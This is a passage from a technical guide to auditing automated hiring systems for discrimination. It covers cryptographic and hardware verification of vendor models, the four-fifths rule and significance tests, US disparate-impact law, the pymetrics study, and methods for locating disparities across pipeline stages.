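Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of that trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, the vendor can show that a statement about its model is true without revealing the model. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a code calculated from the model and a secret random value, which prevents it from switching models later. It then runs the model on the auditor's test and produces a proof that the committed model gave the reported result. To make the proof, software turns the calculation into a long series of additions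 and multiplications. The auditor's program then checks a few points at which a false calculation would almost certainly fail. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system, ZkAudit, that also covers training data, so an auditor could ask what share of the training records contain a career break.

Proving a small model's decisions now takes a modest amount of computing time. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), proving one decision by a simple model of tabular data took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. Running the model without a proof takes a few millionths of a second. If the scoring model is that simple, the vendor could prove the scores behind all 5,120 rejections in about an hour. Proving one decision by an image model with 3.5 million parameters took about 8 seconds.

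*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates a limit on the gap between two groups and proves that calculation, instead of proving decisions one by one. The calculation uses the model's parameters and summary figures about the applicants, such as each group's average for every input. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. For the hiring pipeline, the summary figures would have to describe the fields after parsing, or the proof would miss the parser's mistakes with women's dates.

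Proofs for language models take longer. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier system, zkLLM, that needed 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (2026) takes about 92 seconds for a 64-layer model with an input of roughly 4,000 tokens, after a one-time preparation of about 24 minutes per machine. However, its developers have not yet built the mode that keeps the model secret.

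Secure hardware is faster. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory and signs a statement of what software it is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the vendor loads its model into this environment, the auditor loads the test, and neither sees the other's files. The hardware runs the test and signs the result together with hashes of the model and the test. The vendor later runs the live model in the same kind of environment, which attaches to each answer a signed statement that it came from the tested model.

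Their prototype used ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Newer graphics processors have the protection built in. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that the protection slows a language model by 1 to 3 per cent when the software is well configured, but by 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. In *EnclaveX* (2026), producing and checking the signed statement took about 1.2 seconds.

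Secure hardware requires everyone to trust its manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack it. Zero-knowledge proofs don't need that trust, but Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that a proof covers the committed model, not the running service. To show that the service uses that model, the vendor has to produce proofs for its live decisions as well, or run the live model in secure hardware.

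Neither technique would reveal the parser's mistake in application 1047 if the vendor used it only on the scoring model.

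## Measuring unequal outcomes for the whole system

With records from the employer and its vendors, the auditor of the hiring pipeline can compare everyone who applied with those the employer invited to interview. It makes sense to start with this overall result before looking at the separate stages, because modules that each pass their own tests can still produce a gap together. The final outcome is also easier to test than most of what precedes it, because the employer either invites an applicant or doesn't. Raghavan and Kim (2024) point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that comparisons of selection rates suit yes-or-no decisions and work badly for résumé parsers, which don't select anyone, or for software that writes about candidates.

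### The basic test

Suppose 1,000 people apply for one of the employer's jobs, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The employer invites 114 people from group A and 55 from group B. The selection rates, *s*, are:

*s*(A) = 114 / 600 = 19%
*s*(B) = 55 / 400 = 13.75%

Group A has the higher rate, so for group B:

impact ratio = *s*(B) / *s*(A) = 13.75 / 19 = 0.72

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The auditor's fairness criterion uses the same threshold, so the employer must justify the gap. If the employer had invited people from group B at group A's rate, it would have invited 76 of them, 21 more than it did.

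The ratio measures the size of the gap but not whether chance could explain it. For that, the auditor can use a two-proportion z-test, which starts from the selection rate of both groups together, *p* = 169 / 1,000 = 0.169. With *n* for the number of applicants in a group,

*z* = (*s*(A) − *s*(B)) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*(A) + 1/*n*(B)))

= (0.19 − 0.1375) / √(0.169 × 0.831 × (1/600 + 1/400))

= 0.0525 / 0.0242 = 2.17

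The denominator, 0.0242, is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if everyone had the same probability of an invitation. The observed gap is 2.17 times as large. By convention, a *z* of 1.96 or more in either direction is statistically significant, because chance would produce one only 5 per cent of the time. Chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, about 3 per cent of the time.

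The job therefore shows adverse impact, because the gap is large and chance alone would rarely produce it. But the 3 per cent is not the probability that the employer treated everyone fairly, and the test does not identify the cause of the gap. The figures would look the same if fewer people in group B had a licence that the job requires, or if the parser had garbled more of their employment dates.

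The test shows only that the two rates probably differ, not that the true ratio is below 0.8. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.54 to 0.97. Reporting 0.72 without that range makes the result sound more exact than it is.

### Where the four-fifths rule comes from and where it misleads

Four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), published the rule in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures because they wanted a simple way to decide which employers to look at. An employer whose test had no adverse impact did not have to prove that the test predicted job performance. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) includes exceptions that people often forget. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical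 and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual set of applicants.

Raghavan and Kim give an example of the trouble with small numbers, in which two firms hire 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. The first two rows of this table are their firms, and the other two show what happens as the numbers grow:

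| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 20% and 19.5% | 0.98 | 2.8 |

The smallest firm hired three men and two women. This is the most even way to divide five jobs between two groups of ten, yet the firm fails the four-fifths rule. In the last row the difference is half a percentage point, which hardly affects anyone's chances, but it is statistically significant because there are so many applicants. An auditor should therefore look at both the ratio and the *z*, as US courts tend to do. For very small groups, Fisher's exact test is more reliable than the z-test because it counts every way of sharing out the same number of jobs among the same applicants.

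No test can make up for a lack of data, however. If an employer's true selection rates were 20 and 16 per cent, an auditor would need roughly 1,450 applicants in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. Most vacancies attract far fewer people, so a non-significant result is weak evidence of fairness. Under the US guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), an employer that has made too few selections to judge should keep collecting data.

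The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. In another of Raghavan and Kim's examples, an employer that hires 2 per cent of white and 1.5 per cent of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. An employer that hires 90 per cent of white and 73 per cent of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, even though it rejects 27 per cent of Black applicants and only 10 per cent of white ones.

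Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, note that the result changes when rejection rates are compared instead of selection rates. In the invented pipeline, the employer rejects 81 per cent of group A and 86.25 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.94, which looks harmless. They also criticise a common software version of the measure, which divides by the majority group's selection rate rather than that of the group with the highest rate. If a minority group does best, that version misses gaps between it and everyone else.

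Another weakness is that vendors can design a model to pass. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who test a model for gaps, remove the data that contribute to them, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. This can make the model fairer, but it can also be a way to avoid lawsuits. An employer could also pick a cut-off at which two groups pass at equal rates, even though one group ranks well below the other. If a recruiter then works down the list from the top, the lower-ranked group still gets fewer interviews. Both tactics are harder if the auditor chooses a period in advance and tests who gets an interview during it.

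### The rule's legal standing

The Supreme Court wrote in 1988 that the four-fifths rule had "not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts", and the rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination. A US plaintiff who claims disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice has an unequal effect, must first present evidence of that effect. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that works as well and does less harm. A ratio below 0.8 can help with the first step but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

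Even that status is now uncertain. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion issued by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel on 9 June 2026, concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It would allow disparate-impact claims only when a practice suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would require plaintiffs to show which practice caused the gap. It still accepts statistics as evidence of intent. The opinion does not address age discrimination.

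Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal to withdraw the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC had not yet issued a final rule, and that its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. But the opinion does not bind the courts, and Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into the statute in 1991. The law firm Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) says the liability "will not disappear" with the guidelines.

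An auditor can keep 0.8 as an agreed threshold whatever happens to the guidelines, as long as the report doesn't present it as a legal test. The employer should respond to the result carefully. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had discriminated by throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Inviting 21 more people from group B because of their group could create the same problem. Fixing the parser so that it reads everyone's dates correctly is much easier to defend.

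### How pooling hides gaps

The result for one job may not hold for the next, and combining them can be misleading. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for each of two other jobs:

| | Group A invited | Group B invited | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60% | 30% | 0.5 for group B |
| Office job | 30% | 60% | 0.5 for group A |
| Both jobs together | 45% | 45% | 1.0 |

Each job has a severe gap between groups, but the combined results look perfectly fair. A member of group B who wanted the warehouse job is still at a disadvantage.

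Pooling can also create a gap between groups that does not exist in any individual job. Suppose one job invites half of the applicants from each group and another invites a tenth. If 80 of 100 people in group A apply for the first job, 80 of 100 in group B apply for the second, and everyone else applies for the other job, the pooled rates are 42 and 18 per cent. The ratio is 0.43, although each job invited both groups at the same rate.

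The auditor should therefore test each job separately. The employer's fairness criterion covers everyone who applied in six months, and it should have included the words "for each job". Under the US guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2000), employers should likewise keep information on adverse impact "for each job".

If the jobs are too small to test one by one, the auditor can calculate how many invitations group B would receive for each job if both groups were invited at equal rates, then add up the differences between the actual and expected numbers. For example, if 8 of 20 applicants belong to group B and the employer invites 5 people, the expected number for group B is 2. This method, the Mantel–Haenszel test, removes the false gap that arises when groups apply for different jobs. Gaps in opposite directions still cancel out,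 so the auditor should also look at the individual jobs.

### What job-by-job testing found at pymetrics

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records of 4.2 million applications, which about 3.4 million people made for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, on average 58 per cent of the applicants for each position.

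Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives an impact ratio of 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

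| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction is necessary because running hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance. Even if all 772 positions were fair, about 19 would show a significant gap against Black applicants in a simple comparison with one other group. Comparing Black applicants with whichever group did best raises that number.

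The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep false alarms to about 5 per cent of the positions it flags. It ranks the results from least to most likely to arise by chance and sets stricter limits on that probability for results nearer the top. With 772 tests, the limit is 0.05/772, or about 0.00006, for the first result, twice that for the second, and so on. The method finds the last result in the ranking that meets its limit, then flags that result and all those above it.

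An auditor who tests several jobs at one employer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If the job in the worked example were the strongest result among ten, the threshold for significance would be 0.005, and its probability of 0.03 would no longer be significant. The auditor could still report it as a reason to collect more data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for law enforcement, because an agency can choose to investigate a single employer.

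About 31 per cent of Black applicants applied for at least one of the 82 positions, and those positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. If pymetrics had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected group for each affected position, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. There was little adverse impact by sex alone. It affected women in 17 positions and men in one. But 44 per cent of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women specifically, which is a good reason to test combinations of groups where there is enough data.

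These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. Outside researchers funded by the company had inspected seven models and confirmed that it trained them to avoid adverse impact. The gaps suggest that passing a test during development doesn't guarantee equal outcomes for actual applicants. The study can't establish that such tools increase racial bias, because it doesn't compare pymetrics with how the same employers would have chosen without it. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the study's researchers, nevertheless makes that claim.

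### Rejection everywhere

Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were not recommended for any of them. The figure was 4 per cent among those who applied for exactly ten, but this represents only about 21 of 522 people. If the decisions were independent, an average rejection rate of 42 per cent would mean that only about 3 per cent of people who applied for four positions were rejected every time. The researchers' more careful calculation, which uses the rejection rates of the positions each person applied for, also gave lower figures than they observed.

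Pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor set of results could affect every application they made for most of a year. It also used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company. An employer testing only its own jobs could not detect effects that span companies, because it can't see what happens to its applicants elsewhere.

To check whether any applicant would be rejected by every model, the researchers had pymetrics use 495 models to score a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. At least 52 models recommended each of them. But when the researchers simulated people applying for jobs similar to those they had sought, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

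The researchers attribute the pattern to many employers sharing one vendor. They compare it with the earlier study that sent invented applications to large US companies, where rejection by every employer was about as common as independent decisions would produce. This comparison is weaker support than it seems, because the earlier study used résumés designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants vary, and weak applicants would collect more rejections even from employers with nothing in common. The pymetrics records contain no separate measure of ability, so the researchers can't tell how much of the pattern comes from the shared vendor.

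The findings on race are also limited because the data lack the race of 60 per cent of applicants and the employers' final decisions. The data end in 2022 and come from one vendor that used games, so the percentages may not apply to software that reads résumés today. The most useful finding for an auditor, which doesn't depend on these percentages, is that a vendor can pass a pooled test even when many of its customers' jobs fail individually. The researchers therefore recommend testing each job separately, and note that the official example for New York City's audit law appears to pool everything.

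### Other measures of fairness

Equal selection rates are only one idea of fairness, and an employer with a low ratio may reply that the groups differ in qualifications. Other measures take qualifications into account:

| Measure | What should be equal | Where it fits | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | The share of each group that gets the favourable outcome | A first check, or when nobody trusts the record of who was qualified | Outcomes and groups |
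| True-positive rates | The share of qualified people who are successful | Jobs, loans and benefits, where the main harm is turning away someone who qualifies | A reliable record of who was qualified, including among those rejected |
| Error rates | The share of qualified people the system rejects and the share of unqualified people it accepts | Decisions where both mistakes do serious harm, such as detention before trial | The same |
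| Calibration | The share of people with a given score who turn out to be qualified | Scores that someone reads as a probability | Scores and later results |
| Similar treatment | The outcomes of people who differ only in ways that should not matter | Individual complaints and matched test applications | An agreed definition of "similar" |

Choosing among group fairness tests requires assumptions about the world as well as about the system. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) examines the assumptions that could justify four common tests. For instance, someone who thinks past performance ratings are accurate has reason to compare true-positive rates, while someone who thinks the ratings are biased has reason to compare selection rates instead.

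It would be convenient to require all of these measures at once, but that is generally impossible. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and more people in group C are qualified than in group D. The system finds 80 per cent of the qualified people in either group and mistakenly accepts 10 per cent of the others:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
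| Qualified and accepted | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Unqualified and accepted | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| Share of accepted people who are qualified | 40 of 45 (89%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

The error rates are equal, but the selection rates are not, and the impact ratio is 0.53. Calibration fails too, because a pass means an 89 per cent chance of being qualified in group C and a 67 per cent chance in group D. The general formula shows why. If *q* is the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the share of unqualified people the system accepts, then

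share of accepted people who are qualified = *tq* / (*tq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

Even with the same *t* and *f* for both groups, the result still depends on *q*. The two groups can have equal results only if they have the same share of qualified people or the system never accepts an unqualified person. Even a perfect system, which accepts everyone who is qualified and nobody else, would have selection rates of 50 and 20 per cent here.

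Forcing the selection rates to match creates other inequalities. To accept 45 people from group D, the system would have to accept at least 25 unqualified people. That is 31 per cent of the unqualified people in that group, compared with 10 per cent in group C. Equally unqualified applicants would then have different chances of being accepted depending on their group, which violates similar treatment.

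The argument over COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, was partly about this conflict. ProPublica objected that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both statements can be true if recorded reoffending rates differ between the groups, so an auditor has to decide which mistake matters more before seeing the results.

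For the hiring pipeline, selection rates are the practical place to start. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) defines the gap in true-positive rates using a "true label", meaning whether each applicant really was suitable. The employer doesn't have that label for the people it rejected, because it never saw them work. Raghavan and Kim point out that the scoring vendor may have labels for the data it used to develop the model. The vendor could then calculate the rates for each group, but whether they are meaningful would depend on what it counted as suitable.

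### Passing a test against the wrong target

US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It predicted what each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, report that researchers who examined the algorithm in 2019 found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. Choosing by need instead of cost would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

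The algorithm predicted costs well, so an auditor who checked whether patients with the same score later had similar costs would have found little wrong. Comparing selection rates would have avoided the mistake of using cost as the target, but it might have missed part of the problem, because equal rates still give a sicker group too little care. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health.

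The hiring pipeline could have the same flaw if the scoring model learned from recruiters' past choices. A model that penalizes career breaks as the recruiters did could still have equal true-positive rates for men and women, because the people they had wrongly rejected would count as unqualified, and rejecting similar applicants would not count as an error. The pymetrics models had a similar target, since they were meant to identify people who resembled current employees.

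Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to identify who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why the measure they used represents the real goal. For the scoring model, the auditor could ask for job-performance ratings of the people the employer hired and check whether those with higher scores were rated higher. This would test the model against something other than the choices it was trained to reproduce, but it would not show how rejected applicants would have performed, and managers' ratings can also be biased.

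## Finding the stage where a disparity arises

The employer invited 19 per cent of group A and 13.75 per cent of group B to interview, a ratio of 0.72. To find where group B fell behind, the auditor follows the same 1,000 applicants through the pipeline and counts how many from each group pass each stage. A stage is any point at which people can drop out or be treated differently.

Applicants for this job had to pass three stages. The parser had to extract enough fields for a score, the score had to reach the cut-off, and the recruiter had to choose the applicant.

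| Stage | Group A | Group B | Ratio, B to A | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 570 of 600 (95%) | 340 of 400 (85%) | 0.89 | 5.4 |
| Scoring and cut-off | 285 of 570 (50%) | 153 of 340 (45%) | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| Recruiter's choice | 114 of 285 (40%) | 55 of 153 (36%) | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Whole pipeline | 114 of 600 (19%) | 55 of 400 (13.75%) | 0.72 | 2.2 |

Every stage clears the 0.8 threshold, so both vendors and the recruiter could each report a pass even though the pipeline as a whole falls below it. The rules don't clearly prevent this. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that regulations don't specify whether to apply the four-fifths rule at screening, interview or final hiring. New York City's law requires an audit of "the automated tool", but it is unclear which modules that covers in a system with several connected ones, and an audit of the scoring model alone would give 0.90.

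### Why the ratios multiply

Each percentage in the table counts only the people who reached that stage. For group B, the three fractions therefore cancel when multiplied:

340/400 × 153/340 × 55/153 = 55/400

The same is true of group A, so dividing one group's rates by the other's gives

0.895 × 0.900 × 0.899 = 0.724

This is arithmetic, so it holds whatever the applicants' qualifications are and however the stages affect one another. But the auditor must keep the same group's rate in the numerator at every stage. An impact ratio normally divides by the higher rate. If the recruiter favoured group B by a ratio of 1.25, following that convention would turn the ratio into 0.8 and count group B's advantage as a further disadvantage.

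The calculation also assumes a single route to an interview. According to the employer's system record, a recruiter decides whether to invite applicants who have no score, so a recruiter should have considered the 90 people whose files the parser couldn't read. The employer invited none of them. If it had invited any, the auditor would have to add up the invitations from both routes before comparing the groups.

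Small gaps compound across stages. Three stages with ratios of 0.8 would leave group B with about half of group A's chance of an interview. To keep the overall ratio at 0.8, three equal stages would each need a ratio of about 0.93, and seven would each need about 0.97.

The auditor can also estimate how many invitations group B loses at each stage. If group B had matched group A's pass rate at parsing only, it would have received about 6.5 more invitations. The figure is 6.1 for scoring and 6.2 for the recruiter. These add up to 18.8 rather than the full gap of 21, because the extra people who pass one stage still face lower pass rates at the others. Taking logarithms avoids this problem by turning the product of the stages' pass rates into a sum. On that scale, parsing accounts for 34 per cent of the gap and the other two stages for 33 per cent each.

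The three gaps differ much more in strength of evidence than in size. The parser failed on 15 per cent of group B's files and 5 per cent of group A's, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The four-fifths rule doesn't flag it because most people in both groups pass. Chance could easily explain the gaps at the other two stages, but only 438 people reached the recruiter, too few to rule out a real disparity there. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 4 percentage points at that stage, the auditor would need roughly 2,200 people from each group.

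### Fair modules in an unfair pipeline

Selection rates always multiply, but other measures of fairness may not. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, studied a process with an interview decision followed by a hiring decision. They used equal opportunity, which means equal true-positive rates. For each group,

Pr(hired, if qualified) = Pr(interviewed, if qualified) × Pr(hired, if qualified and interviewed)

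The two ratios between groups therefore multiply as well, if nobody gets the job without an interview and "qualified" means qualified for the job throughout. The second condition often fails because the person or software choosing whom to interview sees only a résumé. Bower and colleagues give the example of someone who has the skills for the job but never had guidance on writing a good résumé.

Suppose 100 people in each group could do the job, but only 90 in group A and 60 in group B have a résumé that shows it. The screening software passes those 90 and 60 people, and the interviewer hires every capable person who reaches the interview. Neither stage makes an error by its own standard, yet the employer hires 90 people from group A and 60 from group B, a ratio of 0.67.

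Another of Bower and colleagues' examples shows why final totals can't reveal which stage caused a disparity. A company has 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, 20 interviews and two jobs. If it triples minority applicants' chances relative to everyone else's at the interview stage, they get half a job between them on average, compared with a fifth of a job under equal treatment. Tripling their chances at the hiring stage instead has the same result. A late stage can't always repair an earlier disparity, though, because if only one or two minority applicants reach the interview, hiring them all may still leave the group at a disadvantage.

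Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, start from a different idea of fairness, that similar people should have similar chances. They prove that parts which are fair separately can be unfair together. In one of their examples, a job advertiser and a seller of household goods compete for the same space on a web page. Suppose a new parent and a person without children are equally suited to the job, and the job advertiser bids for each of them half the time. The seller bids for the new parent 80 per cent of the time and for the other person 20 per cent, and always wins when both advertisers bid. The new parent then sees the job advertisement 10 per cent of the time and the other person 40 per cent, although neither advertiser has treated anyone unfairly by the standards of its own business.

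Comparing men and women might not reveal this. If the job advertiser notices that too few women see its advertisement and bids more for all women, it will mostly reach more women without children, while the seller still outbids it for mothers. The totals for men and women could then match even though too few mothers see the advertisement. The hiring auditor faces the same risk with career breaks.

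Even a retry can create a disparity. In another example from Dwork and Ilvento, everyone in one group has a 75 per cent chance of success, while in the other group half the people have a 50 per cent chance and half are certain to succeed. Both groups average 75 per cent after one attempt, but after two independent attempts the first group's success rate is 93.75 per cent and the second's is 87.5 per cent. If a parser behaved like this, its vendor could find equal error rates when testing one attempt per file, while an employer whose software tries twice could get unequal ones.

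They also show that a carefully designed system can be fair even if its parts look unfair. Testing the parts separately is therefore not enough to tell whether a system is fair.

The settings that combine modules can matter as much as the modules themselves. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at LinkedIn, analyse job recommendation systems in *From Models to Systems*. One model predicts whether a user will click on a job, another predicts whether the user will apply, and a single set of weights combines the predictions for all users. If one group prefers jobs that sound attractive and another prefers jobs that fit their background, the shared weights will suit one group better, even if each model is equally accurate for both groups. Before these models run, a faster program narrows millions of jobs to hundreds or thousands, and the later models cannot recommend a good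 job that it left out.

In *Fairness Under Composition*, the unfairness comes from how modules combine. It can also come from how people are grouped. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) describes an extreme case, which in hiring might work as follows. An employer divides 1,000 applicants into ten batches of 100 and draws one batch at random. It gives everyone in that batch the top score if it is batch 7, and zero otherwise. Both steps look fair, because every applicant has the same one-in-ten chance of being drawn and people in the same batch always get the same score. But applicants in batch 7 have a 10 per cent chance of the top score, while equally good applicants in the other batches have none.

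The choice of batches could do serious harm if, for example, someone had put everyone with a career break in batch 6. Dwork and colleagues describe a more realistic version, in which a company nearly always puts minority employees in a team with a stronger colleague from the majority and then promotes the best performer in each team. An auditor who checks only who joined a team and whether its best performer was promoted will find nothing wrong. The auditor needs to compare similar people across teams or, in the hiring pipeline, across batches, vacancies and recruiters.

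### Replacing or removing one module

Pass rates show the stage where people drop out, which may not be the stage where the problem began. The woman with the career break passed the parsing stage because the parser produced enough fields for a score. But the parser's error lowered that score, so she appears in the table as a loss at the cut-off.

The auditor can separate the effects of the two modules by replacing one and leaving the other unchanged. Suppose staff type in the correct employment dates for all 910 people who received a score, and the scoring vendor reruns version 3.1 of its model with the same cut-off. In group A, 288 people pass instead of 285, and in group B, 167 pass instead of 153. The ratio at this stage rises from 0.90 to 0.97, so most of the gap that appeared at scoring came from the parser.

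Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, developed a measure for such tests. They run a pipeline with and without one step and look only at the people whose result changes. For each group, they subtract the number who lose a favourable result because of the step from the number who gain one, and divide by the size of the group. The difference between the two groups is the effect of the step. In the hiring example, using correct dates has an effect of

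14/340 − 3/570 = 3.6 percentage points in favour of group B.

They applied this to 37 pipelines that prepare data and then make a prediction. One predicts whether people in a German data set are good credit risks. Without its two preparation steps, the pipeline favoured men by 11.7 percentage points, and with both it favoured women by half a point. A step that keeps only the most informative data fields changed the prediction from good to bad for 3.6 per cent of men and 1.1 per cent of women. This step worked against men in a pipeline that otherwise favoured them, and the overall result was nearly equal for men and women.

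Biswas and Rajan suggest deliberately choosing a later step whose effect offsets that of an earlier one. This can improve the totals, but the people who gain from the later step may not be the ones who lost from the earlier one. In the hiring pipeline, repairing the parser would be better than adding a module that favours group B.

Some modules can't just be removed. A model that needs numbers won't run without the step that turns words into numbers, so Biswas and Rajan replace such steps with an alternative. Nobody can rerun the recruiter's decision, but the auditor could ask other recruiters to judge copies of the same applications, including the language model's summary with only a random half of them.

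Replacing a faulty module with a perfect version may not change the results if a later module makes poor use of its output. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, tested an investment program in a simulated market by replacing its modules with perfect versions. One module was poor at detecting market crises, yet giving the true state of the market to the next module, which generated possible future returns, made no detectable difference to the results. The second module preserved only 29 per cent of the true difference in average returns between good markets and crises, so it made poor use of even perfect information. Alzahrani therefore records such a result as "unresolved" rather than as proof that the replaced module was harmless. Similarly, if a hiring system's scoring model ignored dates, correcting the parser's date errors would change nothing, but those errors would affect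 scores once the vendor released a model that used dates.

### Comparing the data that pass between modules

The auditor can also look for differences in what one module passes to the next. A direct method is to run the whole system on copies of a case that differ only in the person's group and compare the output of every module.

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) did this with teams of five AI agents that judged how urgently emergency patients needed care. They used 120 real cases and changed only the patient's stated race. Across five language models and four ways of connecting the agents, all 20 combinations rated Black patients as needing more urgent care on average than white patients. The average gap was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale. But when the agents answered separately, changing the patient's race altered the result by at least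 one level in 6 to 11 per cent of readings.

The researchers then deleted every mention of race from the information that reached the final step. This moved the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level and didn't consistently reduce it, because the earlier agents' ratings and recommendations already reflected the patient's race. An employer that hides applicants' sex from the recruiter could have the same problem if the scores and summaries the recruiter sees already depend on sex.

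These were experimental teams working on cases from one source, so the size and direction of the gap may not carry over to other systems. More generally, matched copies can reveal the effect of a label, but if both copies contain the same career break, they can't show that career breaks are more common among women.

A disparity that arises inside the system may also disappear before it affects anyone. In one of the team designs, Wang and colleagues found that during their discussion the agents leaned towards ordering more scans for men, although the final decisions showed no gap between the sexes. They regard this as a hidden bias that audits miss. Such a bias is a good reason to monitor the system, but an auditor should report it separately from unequal treatment of patients.

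When matched copies aren't practical, the auditor can use a probe, a simple model trained to guess each person's group from the data that one module sends to another. If the probe guesses better than the same model trained on shuffled labels, the data contain information about the group, which the next module may or may not use.

### A gap upstream and too few cases at the decision

In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) combined several of these tests to audit MTikGuard, a published system for flagging TikTok videos that are unsuitable for children. They rebuilt the system from its public description and code, then tested it on 790 clips. Of these, 482 were in Vietnamese and 234 in English, and software couldn't identify the language of the other 74.

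MTikGuard examines video frames together with a text that combines speech and on-screen words. It uses only the first 64 word pieces of this text, which are the short fragments a language model splits text into.

| Point in the system | Comparison | Cases available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text limit | Share of a typical clip's text that the system keeps | All 790 clips | 57.4% for Vietnamese, 76.2% for English; statistically significant |
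| Internal data | Whether a probe can identify the language group | All 790 clips | Yes from the text data, no from the video data |
| Decision | Share of safe clips wrongly flagged | 142 Vietnamese, 46 English, 12 unidentified | 9.9%, 8.7% and 16.7%; no significant difference |

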